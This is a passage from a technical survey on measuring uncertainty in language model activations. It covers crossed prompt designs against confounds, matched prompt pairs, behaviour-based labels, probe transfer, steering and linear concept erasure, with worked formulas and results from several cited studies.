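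| Hedge | I may have asked this before. The ticket costs 12 pounds and the fee is 3 pounds. What is the total? | I may have asked this before. The ticket costs 12 pounds and the fee is in pounds. What is the total? |

Neighbouring prompts differ by one word, and all four end in the same question. The hedge is deliberately about something irrelevant to the total. If the prompt read "the fee may be 3 pounds", the hedge would make the total uncertain, and the two factors could no longer vary separately. The prompts with a missing fee still contain one fewer number, which is a confound. Other wordings could add an irrelevant number to those prompts.

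Let $\mu_{hm}$ be the average activation in one cell of the table, over many such questions. Here $h$ is 1 if the prompt has a hedge and $m$ is 1 if the fact is missing. The main effect of the missing fact is the average of its effects without and with a hedge:

$$v_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{01} - \mu_{00}) + (\mu_{11} - \mu_{10})\big]$$

Each bracket compares prompts with the same hedging, so the effect of hedging cancels. The subtraction keeps any part of the direction for missing information that overlaps with the hedge direction, which projecting out the hedge direction would remove.

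Natural text tends to contain only two opposite cells of the table: hedged prompts about unknown things and plain prompts about known ones. The difference between their means, $\mu_{11} - \mu_{00}$, is the sum of the two main effects. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses the same algebra to separate whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct.

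Researchers can also use the formula to remove the bias from existing prompts if all four cells contain some, but uneven cells make the estimate noisier. For example, suppose 90% of 500 uncertain prompts and 10% of 500 certain prompts contain a hedge. The two small cells then have 50 prompts each, and the main effect is about as noisy as one estimated from 180 prompts per set with evenly filled cells.

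The design also measures whether the two factors interact:

$$v_{HM} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{11} - \mu_{10}) - (\mu_{01} - \mu_{00})\big]$$

The interaction cancels out of the main effect but affects how to interpret it. Suppose a missing fee moves the activation by 1 along some direction in a plain prompt but only by 0.2 in a hedged one. The main effect is 0.6, which describes neither case, and the interaction is −0.4. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits activations into a mean, additive terms and interactions, and studies the interactions themselves. A study of uncertainty should at least report the size of the interactions.

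Each added factor doubles the number of cells. Crossing missing information with hedging, length, negation and the last word would take 32 cells, some of which may be hard to fill with natural sentences. Most published studies cross one confound at a time, as *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does with prompt format. None of the three uncertainty studies below uses a fully crossed design.

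### Matched pairs for four kinds of uncertainty

Braun and colleagues wrote twelve matched pairs of prompts for each of four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Each pair has one prompt with the problem and one that resolves it, and neither contains words of doubt. For example, the resolved version of the van problem replaces "it was loaded" with "the morning van was loaded". The resolved shipment problem gives the handling charge as 85 pounds, while in the other version the charge was never recorded. In the resolved account problem, both documents give a balance of 4,200 pounds instead of disagreeing.

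They computed each difference-of-means direction in Qwen3.5-27B, an open reasoning model, and compared it with the directions for the 248,320 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Among the tokens closest to the ambiguity direction, "ambiguous" ranked second and "ambiguity" fifth. For conflicting evidence, "controversial" ranked second and "contentious" fourth. The prompts were in English, but the direction for missing information matched Chinese and Russian words for being unable as well as the English "inability". The best matches for the four directions were 1.5 to 2 times as close as those for random directions.

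This is good evidence that matched prompts can yield a meaningful direction even when they contain no words of doubt. A direction for hedge words alone could not have produced these results, because the prompts had no hedges to contrast. But the pairs still differ in other ways. "Never recorded" is negative and its replacement, "85 pounds", is not, which might contribute to the match with words like "cannot". Also, only the agreeing documents repeat a number.

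The example for general uncertainty has the most closely matched prompts. A kitten's tag lists its weight as 9 kilograms in one prompt and 4 in the other, and the model has to give the kitten's weight. The prompts differ only in that digit, so they have the same length, syntax and ending. The resulting direction matches words of distrust such as "dubious", but also "weird", "prank", "bizarre" and "sinister". A 9-kilogram kitten would outweigh most adult cats, so the direction probably represents implausibility at least as much as uncertainty.

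Matching the words more closely can't fix this, because the same digit changes both how plausible the weight is and how certain it is. A crossed design could, by adding prompts that vary the two properties separately. In one, a vet has weighed the enormous kitten twice, so its weight is implausible but well established. In another, the tag gives an ordinary weight but the ink has run, so the weight is plausible but uncertain.

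For the other three categories (ambiguity, missing information and conflict), the activation may reflect doubt words in the model's own reasoning. Braun and colleagues took it at the marker that ends the reasoning, where attention could carry information from the reasoning into the activation. They say only that the prompts are free of doubt words, so the reasoning may have contained many. The kitten prompts avoid this problem because the researchers took the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

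Other reasoning models do write words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" when a fact is missing. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from school maths problems and counted these words in the responses.

| Model | Doubt words, complete problem | Doubt words, number missing | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
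| DeepSeek R1 | 4.3 | 44.7 | 1,226 | 3,246 |
| QwQ-32B | 12.4 | 94.1 | 1,896 | 4,780 |

Longer responses explain only part of the increase, because the rate of doubt words per thousand tokens also rose, about fourfold for DeepSeek R1 and threefold for QwQ-32B. The count also leaves out "wait", the most common signal. When four reasoning models voiced uncertainty on maths problems, "wait" appeared 73% of the time and "maybe" 33%, according to *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026).

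These models are older than Qwen3.5-27B, and nobody has published the same count for the twelve pairs. But if Qwen3.5 behaves similarly, the activations come from texts that don't match, even though the prompts do. The three directions have cosines of 0.51 to 0.65 with one another, and either hesitant reasoning or a shared representation of uncertainty could account for part of that similarity. Braun and colleagues also ran a keyword test on the model's reasoning, but it concerned a different score on benchmark questions.

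One check is to take all four directions at the last token of the prompt. Another is to force the same neutral text into the reasoning of both prompts in a pair. Braun and colleagues already used forced counting ("1, 2, 3") to study the effect of length. If the direction for missing information still matched "unable" under either check, the model's own words of doubt could not explain the match.

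### Economic uncertainty

In *Localization and Steering of Economic Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Wang, Pérez and colleagues tested matched statements on a larger scale and added steering. They define uncertainty as the spread of possible outcomes, separate from how good or bad the expected outcome is. By this definition, an expected 10% drop in sales is bad news with low uncertainty, while a possible drop of 5% to 30% is bad news with high uncertainty.

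They built two datasets of 200 pairs each, and both statements in a pair covered the same economic topic. A program assembled the first dataset from templates. For the second, a language model wrote statements in the style of earnings calls, where company executives discuss results with analysts. The researchers encouraged the model to use numerical ranges, conditionals, hedges and conflicting signals. They used 100 pairs from each dataset to extract a direction and kept the other 100 for testing.

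Each statement appeared in a prompt with a definition of economic uncertainty, labelled examples and an instruction to label the statement HIGH or LOW. To find where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct stored the relevant information, the researchers swapped activations from high-uncertainty runs into the matching low-uncertainty runs, as Marks and Tegmark did with Toronto and Chicago. The swap at the statement's closing full stop in layer 12 had the largest effect on the label, so they took the difference of means there.

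The directions from the two datasets had a cosine similarity of 0.50. Each direction perfectly classified held-out statements from its own dataset. The table shows each direction's accuracy on the other dataset, first using the sign of the projection and then using a classifier that also accounts for the source dataset's covariance.

| Source and test dataset | Sign of the projection | With covariance |
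|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls to templates | 100% | 100% |
| Templates to earnings calls | 67% | 95.5% |

With the sign rule, the template direction correctly classified every high-uncertainty earnings-call statement but only 34% of the low-uncertainty ones. A general offset between the datasets could have caused this by pushing most scores above zero while keeping them in the right order. An AUROC would have shown whether the order held, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. The 95.5% obtained after correcting for covariance doesn't show this, since the correction also changes the direction used to separate the statements.

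Steering worked in both datasets. When the researchers added the template direction at the last token of the prompt, the model labelled every earnings-call statement HIGH at a strength of 7 and LOW at −7. It never produced any other word.

#### Separate template banks

The prompts in the template dataset match in topic but not in wording. The five high-uncertainty templates contain phrases such as "non-linear feedback loops" and "a volatile mixture of systemic variables". The five low-uncertainty templates describe something "hard-coded into the implementation phase" or following "a pre-activated protocol". A direction extracted from these templates could represent turbulence versus automation rather than uncertainty. With so few templates, the same phrases almost certainly occur in both the training and the test pairs, so perfect accuracy on held-out pairs is weak evidence that the direction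 represents uncertainty.

The researchers did add two decoy openings. One mentions "moving pieces" and the other quotes "chaotic interplay", so a low-uncertainty statement can contain phrases from the high-uncertainty bank. The decoys cover only those two phrases. Holding out whole templates for testing would have been a stronger check.

Wang and colleagues compare the model with a classifier based on word counts, which reached 69% on the templates and 56% on the earnings calls. They take this as evidence that the model uses broader context than keywords. But the classifier could count only 40 words, such as "uncertain", "risk" and "doubt". The list omits "hard-coded", as well as "could", "may" and "depending", which the instructions for the earnings-call statements suggested. A classifier with the full vocabulary could easily separate the templates, because each template has distinctive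 words. The baseline therefore rules out a short list of synonyms as the explanation but doesn't test most other differences in wording.

Transfer between the datasets addresses this worry better. The earnings-call statements were not built from the templates, so a direction for automation jargon should not help classify them. The direction from the earnings calls also classified every template correctly. Some properties of wording could still transfer, since statements in both datasets may sound definite when uncertainty is low and vague when it is high.

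#### The pending answer

The other weak point is that the correct label, HIGH or LOW, always matches the statement's level of uncertainty. By the time the model reaches the full stop, it has read the definition, the instructions and the labelled examples, and can begin to work out its answer. The direction may therefore represent uncertainty, the answer the model is about to give, or a mixture of the two.

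Transfer between the datasets doesn't show that the direction represents the feature, because both datasets use the same labels. A direction representing the answer the model is about to give would transfer just as well, and it would also explain why steering produced only HIGH and LOW.

Changing the question would separate the two. Suppose the researchers also asked how predictable the outcome is, so that an uncertain statement calls for LOW. If $u$ is the part of the direction due to uncertainty and $a$ the part due to the answer, the original question gives $v_1 = u + a$ and the reversed one gives $v_2 = u - a$. Averaging the two leaves $u$. If $u$ and $a$ are perpendicular, then

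$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{\|u\|^2 - \|a\|^2}{\|u\|^2 + \|a\|^2}$$

A cosine near 1 would mean that the direction mostly reflects uncertainty, and a cosine near −1 that it mostly reflects the answer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) runs a fuller version of this check on other tasks. It uses 108 combinations of symbol set, option order and assignment of symbols to meanings to test whether steering follows the meaning, the symbol or its position.

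Wang and colleagues have no such control, but their investment task removes the label. The model received a company's financial data and a real excerpt from an earnings call, then divided 1,000 dollars between the company's stock and US Treasuries. Without steering, the share it put into stock was 14 percentage points lower with high-uncertainty excerpts than with low-uncertainty ones.

The researchers then added an uncertainty direction at every token, with strengths from −5 to 5. For both kinds of excerpt, positive steering generally moved money out of stock and negative steering moved money into it. There is no obvious reason why a direction that only promoted the word "HIGH" would lower the amount invested, so this result is evidence against the simplest version of the pending-answer explanation.

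Only a narrow range of strengths gave the expected result. At a strength of 1, the model put more money into stock, and at strengths above 4 or below -4, it often failed to follow the instructions and allocated more than 1,000 dollars. According to the text, the direction came from the earnings calls, but according to a figure caption, it was the template direction. The study reports no results for random directions on this task.

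Even a clean effect could be explained by bad news, because pessimism also moves money out of stock. The researchers told the language model that wrote the statements to keep uncertainty separate from sentiment, but they don't report measuring sentiment in the pairs. In one published pair, the low-uncertainty statement is about 22% growth and the high-uncertainty one is about a recovery with no clear date. Their own definition suggests a crossed design that combines both good and bad news with both narrow and wide ranges.

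### Graded doubt in five wordings

A result that holds across several wordings is harder to attribute to any one of them. For example, *Spokes, not a Ring* used five families of wording in Llama 3.1 8B to study graded doubt between two weekdays, in addition to a main set of 6,720 prompts.

| Wording | Most certain | Evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Either/or | X and not Y | X or equally Y |
| Certainty words | Certainly X, not Y | Perhaps X, perhaps Y |
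| Frequency words | Invariably on X, scarcely on Y | Occasionally on X, occasionally on Y |
| Odds | Nine in ten on X, one in ten on Y | One in two on X, one in two on Y |
| Percentages | Ninety percent X, ten percent Y | Fifty percent X, fifty percent Y |

Within each family, the researchers gave all the modifiers the same number of tokens and ran both orders of the two days, which ruled out length and word order as explanations. They used a plane fitted to the seven weekdays in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". Because they didn't extract a direction from the matched prompts, the wording of doubt could not influence the choice of axes.

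Activations moved towards the centre of the weekday ring in every family, and they stayed aligned with one of the two candidate days. In the main set, activations for evenly divided prompts were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than those for fully committed prompts. For neighbouring days, the two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly.

Repetition is a confound in four of the five families. The evenly divided prompt repeats its modifier, as in "perhaps X, perhaps Y", and the most certain prompt doesn't. Repetition can't explain everything, because activations also moved inwards for prompts that expressed intermediate levels of doubt without repetition. The frequency wordings don't necessarily express doubt, since a flight that leaves sometimes on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday may follow a known schedule.

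Numerical wordings lay closer to the centre than verbal ones, so a fixed threshold for "uncertain" would classify prompts with percentages differently from prompts with words. The template direction may have had the same problem with the earnings calls, where most scores fell on one side of zero. Comparing prompts that share a wording avoids this offset.

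## The view that labels should come from the model's own behaviour

The designs described so far all require a researcher to write uncertainty into the prompts, which changes their wording. A researcher can instead collect ordinary questions, measure how uncertain the model is on each one, and contrast the activations for the most and least uncertain questions. Supporters argue that hedge words can't explain the resulting direction, because nobody has added any. The labels are also specific to the model being studied. "What is the 29th largest city in England?" goes in the uncertain group only if that model spreads its probability over several answers. Researchers can label prompts for other features in the same way, for instance by whether the model makes risky choices.

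A model may spread its probability over several tokens because it lacks knowledge, or because the text has several acceptable continuations, as after "My favourite colour is". Statisticians call these epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to separate them by using a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the larger model was confident about a token and the smaller one wasn't, the smaller model probably lacked knowledge. Small linear probes on a model's activations accurately predicted where the larger model would be more confident, and probes trained on one kind of text also worked on others. The separation is approximate because the larger model has gaps too. Using questions with a single correct answer largely avoids the need to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

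### From answer probabilities to a direction

On multiple-choice questions, a researcher can extract the direction in six steps.

1. Collect a few thousand questions with four options and one correct answer, and put them all in the same format.
2. Run the model on each question up to the point where it would answer. Record the activation at the last token and the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, scaled to sum to 1.
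3. Repeat with the options in different orders and average each option's probability over the orders, because a model may favour a particular letter.
4. Compute the entropy of the averaged probabilities.
5. Compute the difference of means between the quarter of the questions with the highest entropy and the quarter with the lowest.
6. Test the direction on questions from a different dataset.

If $p_j$ is the averaged probability of option $j$, the entropy in bits is

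$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{4} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

The entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one option has all the probability, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.24 bits, and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.85. A model that picks A regardless of the content gets an entropy of 2 bits after the averaging in step 3, so it counts as uncertain.

For questions without options, the researcher can use the agreement between sampled answers instead. Correctness is easier to collect, since it needs only one answer per question and an answer key. The two labels differ on confident mistakes, which have low entropy but count as incorrect. The researcher can also use the margin between the best answer and abstaining, as Kumaran and colleagues did. They measured it on trials where the model could abstain, so that the vector would reflect confidence as the model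 uses it in that decision.

As with the HIGH and LOW labels in the study of economic uncertainty, the direction may represent only the upcoming output, in this case how evenly the model spreads its probability over four letters. If the direction represents uncertainty more broadly, it should also predict behaviour when the output isn't a letter.

### Stated confidence and delegation in Llama-3.3-70B

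*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* tests this. The researchers found directions associated with uncertainty in the model's answer logits (the raw scores that become probabilities) on factual multiple-choice questions. They then applied the same directions to the model's stated confidence and to its choice between answering a question and delegating it. The directions transferred to both behaviours and across datasets, and became linked to output about abstaining. Steering with them changed how the model delegated.

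The researchers also tried ablation, which removes the component along a direction from every activation it is applied to:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - (\hat{v} \cdot h)\,\hat{v}$$

Ablation gave weaker and more selective evidence than steering. The study concludes that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary for it. Other directions may hold the same information, so the model can work without these. Or the directions may be able to push the model towards delegating but play only a small part in its ordinary decisions.

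The directions transfer to delegation, so they probably do not represent only the spread over letters. This transfer is weaker evidence against difficulty as a confound, since a model that delegates whenever a question looks hard would also produce it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also found that stated confidence and answer probability are not interchangeable, because the part of each direction not shared with the other shifted abstention in Gemma 4.

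Words of doubt can also affect how often a model delegates. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence of confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning and compared how often the model then delegated. Across 18 experiments with open models, the median difference in delegation rate between the two was 20.6 percentage points. The changes had little to do with whether the model could solve the problem unaided, since a median of 42% were well targeted, only 2 points more than with problems picked at random. A direction for doubtful language could therefore shift delegation much as a direction for answer uncertainty would.

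### Predicting correctness from the question alone

A researcher can keep the model's own words out of the activation by recording it before the model writes anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) did this with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, then let the model answer and marked the result. The direction is the difference between the mean activation for questions the model got right and the mean for those it got wrong. They chose the layer and computed the direction on trivia questions, then tested it on five other question sets.

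The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. "Question text" is a classifier trained on the same trivia results, whose only input is a separate model's embedding of the question.

| Test questions | Direction | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
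| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| School maths word problems | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

On trivia, the question text did better than the direction for the other five models. Good performance on the kind of question used for extraction therefore doesn't show that a direction reflects anything beyond the question's content. Transfer to other kinds of question is better evidence, and on birth years and cities the direction beat both alternatives for all six models.

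The direction failed on the word problems, where its AUROC ranged from 0.499 to 0.601 across the models. More training data didn't help, although 160 trivia questions were enough for robust performance elsewhere. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual correctness differently from correctness in mathematical reasoning.

They also extracted a direction from each of the other datasets. Most of these were nearly perpendicular to one another, though cities and notable people were the main exception. The researchers think some directions captured cues specific to one dataset that happened to correlate with correctness. The trivia direction transferred best, probably because its questions cover many subjects.

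Some models answered some questions with "I don't know", even though the prompt asked for a specific kind of answer. These questions lay further towards the incorrect end of the direction than questions the models attempted and got wrong. Both kinds counted as incorrect during extraction, so the labels alone don't explain the gap, which suggests that the direction tracks something like confidence. Some mistakes towards the correct end also suggest this. For example, Mistral 7B was only a year out on the painter Kazimir Malevich's birth year, and that question had one of the highest scores of any it got wrong.

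### Topic, difficulty and familiar names

Critics reply that labels from behaviour replace one set of confounds with another. In the notable-people data, Mistral's highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A direction that tracks whether the model recognises a famous name would separate correct from incorrect answers well for people, cities and much of trivia, but would be of little use on a word problem about clips sold in April and May, which contains no famous name. Name recognition would not explain the success on simple arithmetic, although the size of the numbers might.

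Choosing more extreme groups doesn't help. Suppose uncertainty and difficulty have perpendicular directions, vary equally strongly, and have a linear relationship with correlation $r$. If the average difference in uncertainty between the groups is $\Delta u$, the expected difference in difficulty is $r\,\Delta u$, so

$$v = \Delta u\,(e_u + r\,e_{\text{difficulty}}), \qquad \cos(v, e_u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

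The cosine is 0.86 when the correlation is 0.6, whether the researcher contrasts the top and bottom halves or the top and bottom tenths. Contrasting more extreme groups reduces the effect of noise, but the difference in the confound between the groups grows in proportion to the difference in the target.

How much activations improve predictions based on the question's content depends on the behaviour being predicted. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes on small models' activations with predictors that use only features of the prompt. The rate of correct answers varied by question category, at 62%, 33% and 20%. For predicting correctness, activations added at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy over the best prompt-based predictor, and within a single category the gain was consistent with zero.

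The same study tested predictions of whether a model would refuse a question or make up an answer. Predictions from the activations beat predictions from the prompt's words by 7.4 points overall, and by 9.6 points on questions about events after the model's training data ended. Refusal may therefore be a better label than correctness for a researcher who wants something the prompt doesn't already reveal.

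Researchers could also cross familiarity with answer spread, as the earlier design crossed hedges with missing facts. Questions about obscure details of famous people's lives would combine familiar names with uncertain answers. The opposite cell would need little-known people about whom the model happens to answer one question consistently. Researchers would assign questions to cells by measuring the model's behaviour, and would probably have to discard many candidates.

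### Response length and the model's own words

If the researcher records the activation after the model has reasoned, response length becomes a confound. Braun and colleagues found that the median incorrect response was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one across their four benchmarks. To control for length, they divided the responses into ten groups by length, computed the AUROC for detecting errors within each group, and averaged the results.

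They applied the control to several scores. Their internal score measures how closely the activation at the end of the reasoning aligns with four uncertainty directions, which they built from lists of words for doubt and certainty. The keyword score is the number of different words from the doubt list that appear in the reasoning. Each cell below gives the AUROC before and after length matching.

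| Model | Length alone | Keyword count | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.701 → 0.521 | 0.559 → 0.521 | 0.731 → 0.663 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.677 → 0.527 | 0.604 → 0.544 | 0.715 → 0.667 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 0.678 → 0.523 | 0.634 → 0.586 | 0.685 → 0.676 |

After length matching on Gemma 4, the internal score kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing, while length kept about 10%. Length therefore explains part of the internal score's success but not most of it. Length matching may be too strict, because uncertainty may itself lead to longer outputs, in which case matching removes some real uncertainty.

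Braun and colleagues also changed the length directly. They had Gemma 4 answer short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and filled its reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting while keeping the answer fixed. The internal score changed modestly and then levelled off. Extra tokens alone therefore have little effect on the score, at least when they are as predictable as counting. The drop after length matching more likely comes from other properties of long responses, such as the difficulty of the questions that prompt them.

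These directions came from word lists, but Braun and colleagues also extracted differences of means from responses labelled correct or incorrect. The direction from Magistral's trivia responses had an AUROC of 0.682 on other trivia responses, but this fell to exactly 0.500, which is chance level, when the responses were matched for length.

Another concern is that words of doubt in the model's reasoning can also influence an activation recorded afterwards. The keyword count did much worse than the internal score on every model. On Gemma 4, 77% of the responses had no word from the list in their reasoning, and Braun and colleagues' full score had an AUROC of 0.686 on these, compared with 0.684 on all responses. But this doesn't show that the internal score alone works equally well without these words, because the full score multiplies it by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities,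 which reaches 0.661 on its own. The list also favours words such as "ambiguous" and "dubious", so a response with no listed words may still express a lot of hesitation in everyday language.

### Answer format and the choice of labels

The method used to decide whether an answer is correct can itself introduce a confound. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic methods of marking short answers, including Rouge, a group of methods that measure word overlap with a reference answer. On 100 science questions, the Rouge version based on the longest shared sequence of words matched a human marker's labels 55% of the time, and a language model judge matched them 94% of the time. Word overlap can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing, so a direction trained on those labels may partly represent phrasing. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the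 highest AUROC.

The prompt also affects how well probes work. Srey and colleagues asked two models to answer multiple-choice questions directly, after one sentence of reasoning, or after longer reasoning. Probes generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning, although the models' answers were no less accurate. The researchers suspect that short explanations add stock phrases without much information about correctness.

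The largest drop came from changing the answer format. Srey and colleagues used short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. For Qwen-3-8B, linear probes on the last token's activation had an average AUROC of 0.792 on a different dataset in the same format, but 0.603 in a different format, so part of what they learned must have been specific to the format. Another probe used just three numbers, two for how much the activations vary across layers and one for the output's entropy. Its AUROC fell only from 0.760 to 0.746.

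These results are for trained probes, and the difference of means seems to transfer better than they do. Braun and colleagues fitted both on 256 labelled responses from one benchmark at a time. The table gives average AUROCs after length matching, on new responses from the same benchmark and on the other benchmarks.

| Model | Difference of means, same → other | Linear probe, same → other |
|---|---|---|
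| Gemma 4 | 0.706 → 0.673 | 0.771 → 0.591 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.661 → 0.631 | 0.756 → 0.616 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 0.640 → 0.624 | 0.720 → 0.635 |

The probe always did better than the difference of means on its own benchmark, but its performance dropped much more on the others. On Gemma 4, the difference of means ended up clearly ahead. A probe's weights can use any cue in the training data that separates right from wrong, including cues absent from other datasets.

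### Repeated runs of one prompt

The strictest version of this approach compares repeated runs of one identical prompt. The researcher samples many answers to each question and keeps the questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. For question $q$, let $\bar{h}_q^{\,\text{wrong}}$ and $\bar{h}_q^{\,\text{right}}$ be the mean activations of the two kinds of run. With $Q$ such questions, the direction is

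$$v = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\big(\bar{h}_q^{\,\text{wrong}} - \bar{h}_q^{\,\text{right}}\big)$$

Topic, difficulty and the fame of any names are the same on both sides, so they cancel, as in a matched pair. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong are excluded.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) explains why ordinary evaluations can't rule out question difficulty as the source of a high AUROC. A predictor that uses only the question gives every run of that question the same score, so its AUROC within a question is exactly 0.5. If the researcher collects only one answer per question, there are no answers to compare within a question, and difficulty alone could produce any AUROC. The researcher can still measure how much the activations add to an explicit question-only predictor.

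Collecting many answers isn't enough if the researcher then pools them. The pooled AUROC averages over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{same}}$ is the number of pairs from the same question, $A_{\text{same}}$ is the share of them that the score ranks correctly, and the other two terms refer to pairs from different questions. Suppose a model answers each of 200 questions ten times and is right five times on each. That gives a million pairs, of which only 5,000 (0.5%) come from the same question.

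*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) applies this formula to scores based on token probabilities. One of these scores, the gap between logits, had an AUROC of 0.801 for pairs from different questions and 0.583 for pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the first figure because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. Most of the score's apparent ability to detect errors came from telling hard questions from easy ones, and directions could have the same weakness.

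Within-question tests of activations are rarer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports one for a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. In 73 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, a probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (confidence interval 64% to 83%). A predictor using token probabilities and features of the question did so 52% of the time.

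A larger set of 237 pairs suggested a simpler explanation. In 78% of them, the incorrect response reached a final answer before the correct one did. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the rest. A classifier that saw only the words of the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. The prompts were identical but the responses weren't, so timing and wording were again confounds.

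The design can't avoid this, because the activation at the last token of the prompt is the same in every run, and runs differ only after the model has started to write. The design can therefore measure whether the activations distinguish a run that is going wrong from one that is going right, but it can't test a question-only direction like that of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. It also can't contrast high and low answer spread, since all runs of a prompt start from the same probabilities and so have the same spread.

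A variant could measure how much the model's answers vary. The researcher would stop several runs of one prompt partway through the reasoning, sample many continuations from each stopping point, and group the points by whether their continuations agree on an answer. Both groups would share the same question, but the reasoning so far would differ, so the researcher would also need a text-only classifier to see how much of the contrast the wording of that reasoning explains.

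## The view that wording effects should be measured and subtracted

Even with matched prompts or behavioural labels, the two sets of activations come from texts that differ somewhat in wording. Supporters of subtraction correct for these differences afterwards. They extract a direction for each difference they can name, such as hedging or length, and project it out of the uncertainty direction. This works on existing prompts, so nobody has to write the awkward combinations that a crossed design needs. It has also worked on a known confound. When Xenos and colleagues skewed a training set towards one topic, projecting out the topic direction fully restored the vector's steering score.

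### Projecting out one direction or several

The researcher needs prompts in which the wording varies and uncertainty doesn't. For hedging, "I may have asked this before" and "I have asked this before" could each precede the same sum with nothing missing. The difference of means between the two sets, scaled to length 1, is the wording direction $\hat{w}$. Projection removes the part of the extracted vector $v$ that lies along it:

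$$v' = v - (v \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

In the earlier worked example, where the features are perpendicular, projecting out hedging improves the extracted vector exactly as much as balancing the hedges did.

Wording directions usually overlap, and subtracting each one separately would then remove the shared part twice. Take $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$, and let $v$ equal $w_1$. Removing both should leave nothing, but subtracting the two projections separately gives $(-0.25, -0.43)$. The researcher therefore first replaces the wording directions with perpendicular unit vectors $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that span the same space, and then computes

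$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v \cdot q_i)\,q_i$$

### Editing the vector or the activations

Applying the one-direction formula to an activation $h$ instead of $v$ gives the ablation used in the study of delegation in Llama-3.3-70B. Editing either $v$ or $h$ gives the same score at a single layer, because $(Pv) \cdot h = v \cdot (Ph)$, where $P$ is the projection.

For steering, removing the wording component from the vector is very different from removing it from the activations. Editing the vector changes only what the researcher adds, and the model can still build up the wording component in later layers in response. Editing the activations at every layer and token removes the component wherever it comes from, including any that the model uses in its ordinary work. If an effect survives the edit to the vector, it doesn't depend on the vector's wording component. Losing the effect when the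 activations are edited shows that it needs that part of activation space, but possibly just because the model needs it to produce an answer.

### Concept erasure and its guarantee

Concept erasure methods edit activations so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen property from them. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes the main ones. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects the classifier's weight vector out of the activations, and repeats until a new classifier can't predict the property. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) prevents linear prediction in one step while changing the activations as little as possible.

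For a property with two values, such as hedged and plain, LEACE has a simple form. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the mean activations of hedged and plain text, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance. The edit is

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The fraction uses the weights of the Fisher discriminant to measure how hedged the activation is, and the edit subtracts that amount along the difference of means. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the weights are the filter and the difference of means is the pattern.

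After the edit, the hedged and plain averages are equal, which is enough to guarantee that a linear probe fitted by least squares or logistic regression can do no better than always predicting the overall share of hedged prompts. Plain projection along $\delta$ also makes the averages equal, but it usually changes the activations more. INLP tends to need several rounds because a classifier's weights rarely point along $\delta$.

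The guarantee covers only linear prediction. Suppose half the hedged prompts lie at −2 on some axis and half at 2, while plain prompts lie at 0. The two groups have the same average, so logistic regression learns nothing, but distance from zero separates them perfectly. Doubt may behave like this in real models. *Spokes, not a Ring* found that doubt moved activations towards the centre of the weekday ring from every side. Across all seven days, doubtful and certain prompts would therefore have nearly the same mean in that plane, and erasure would leave the difference in their distance from the centre. The model's later layers are nonlinear, so they could still use that difference.

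### Risk-taking with twelve controls

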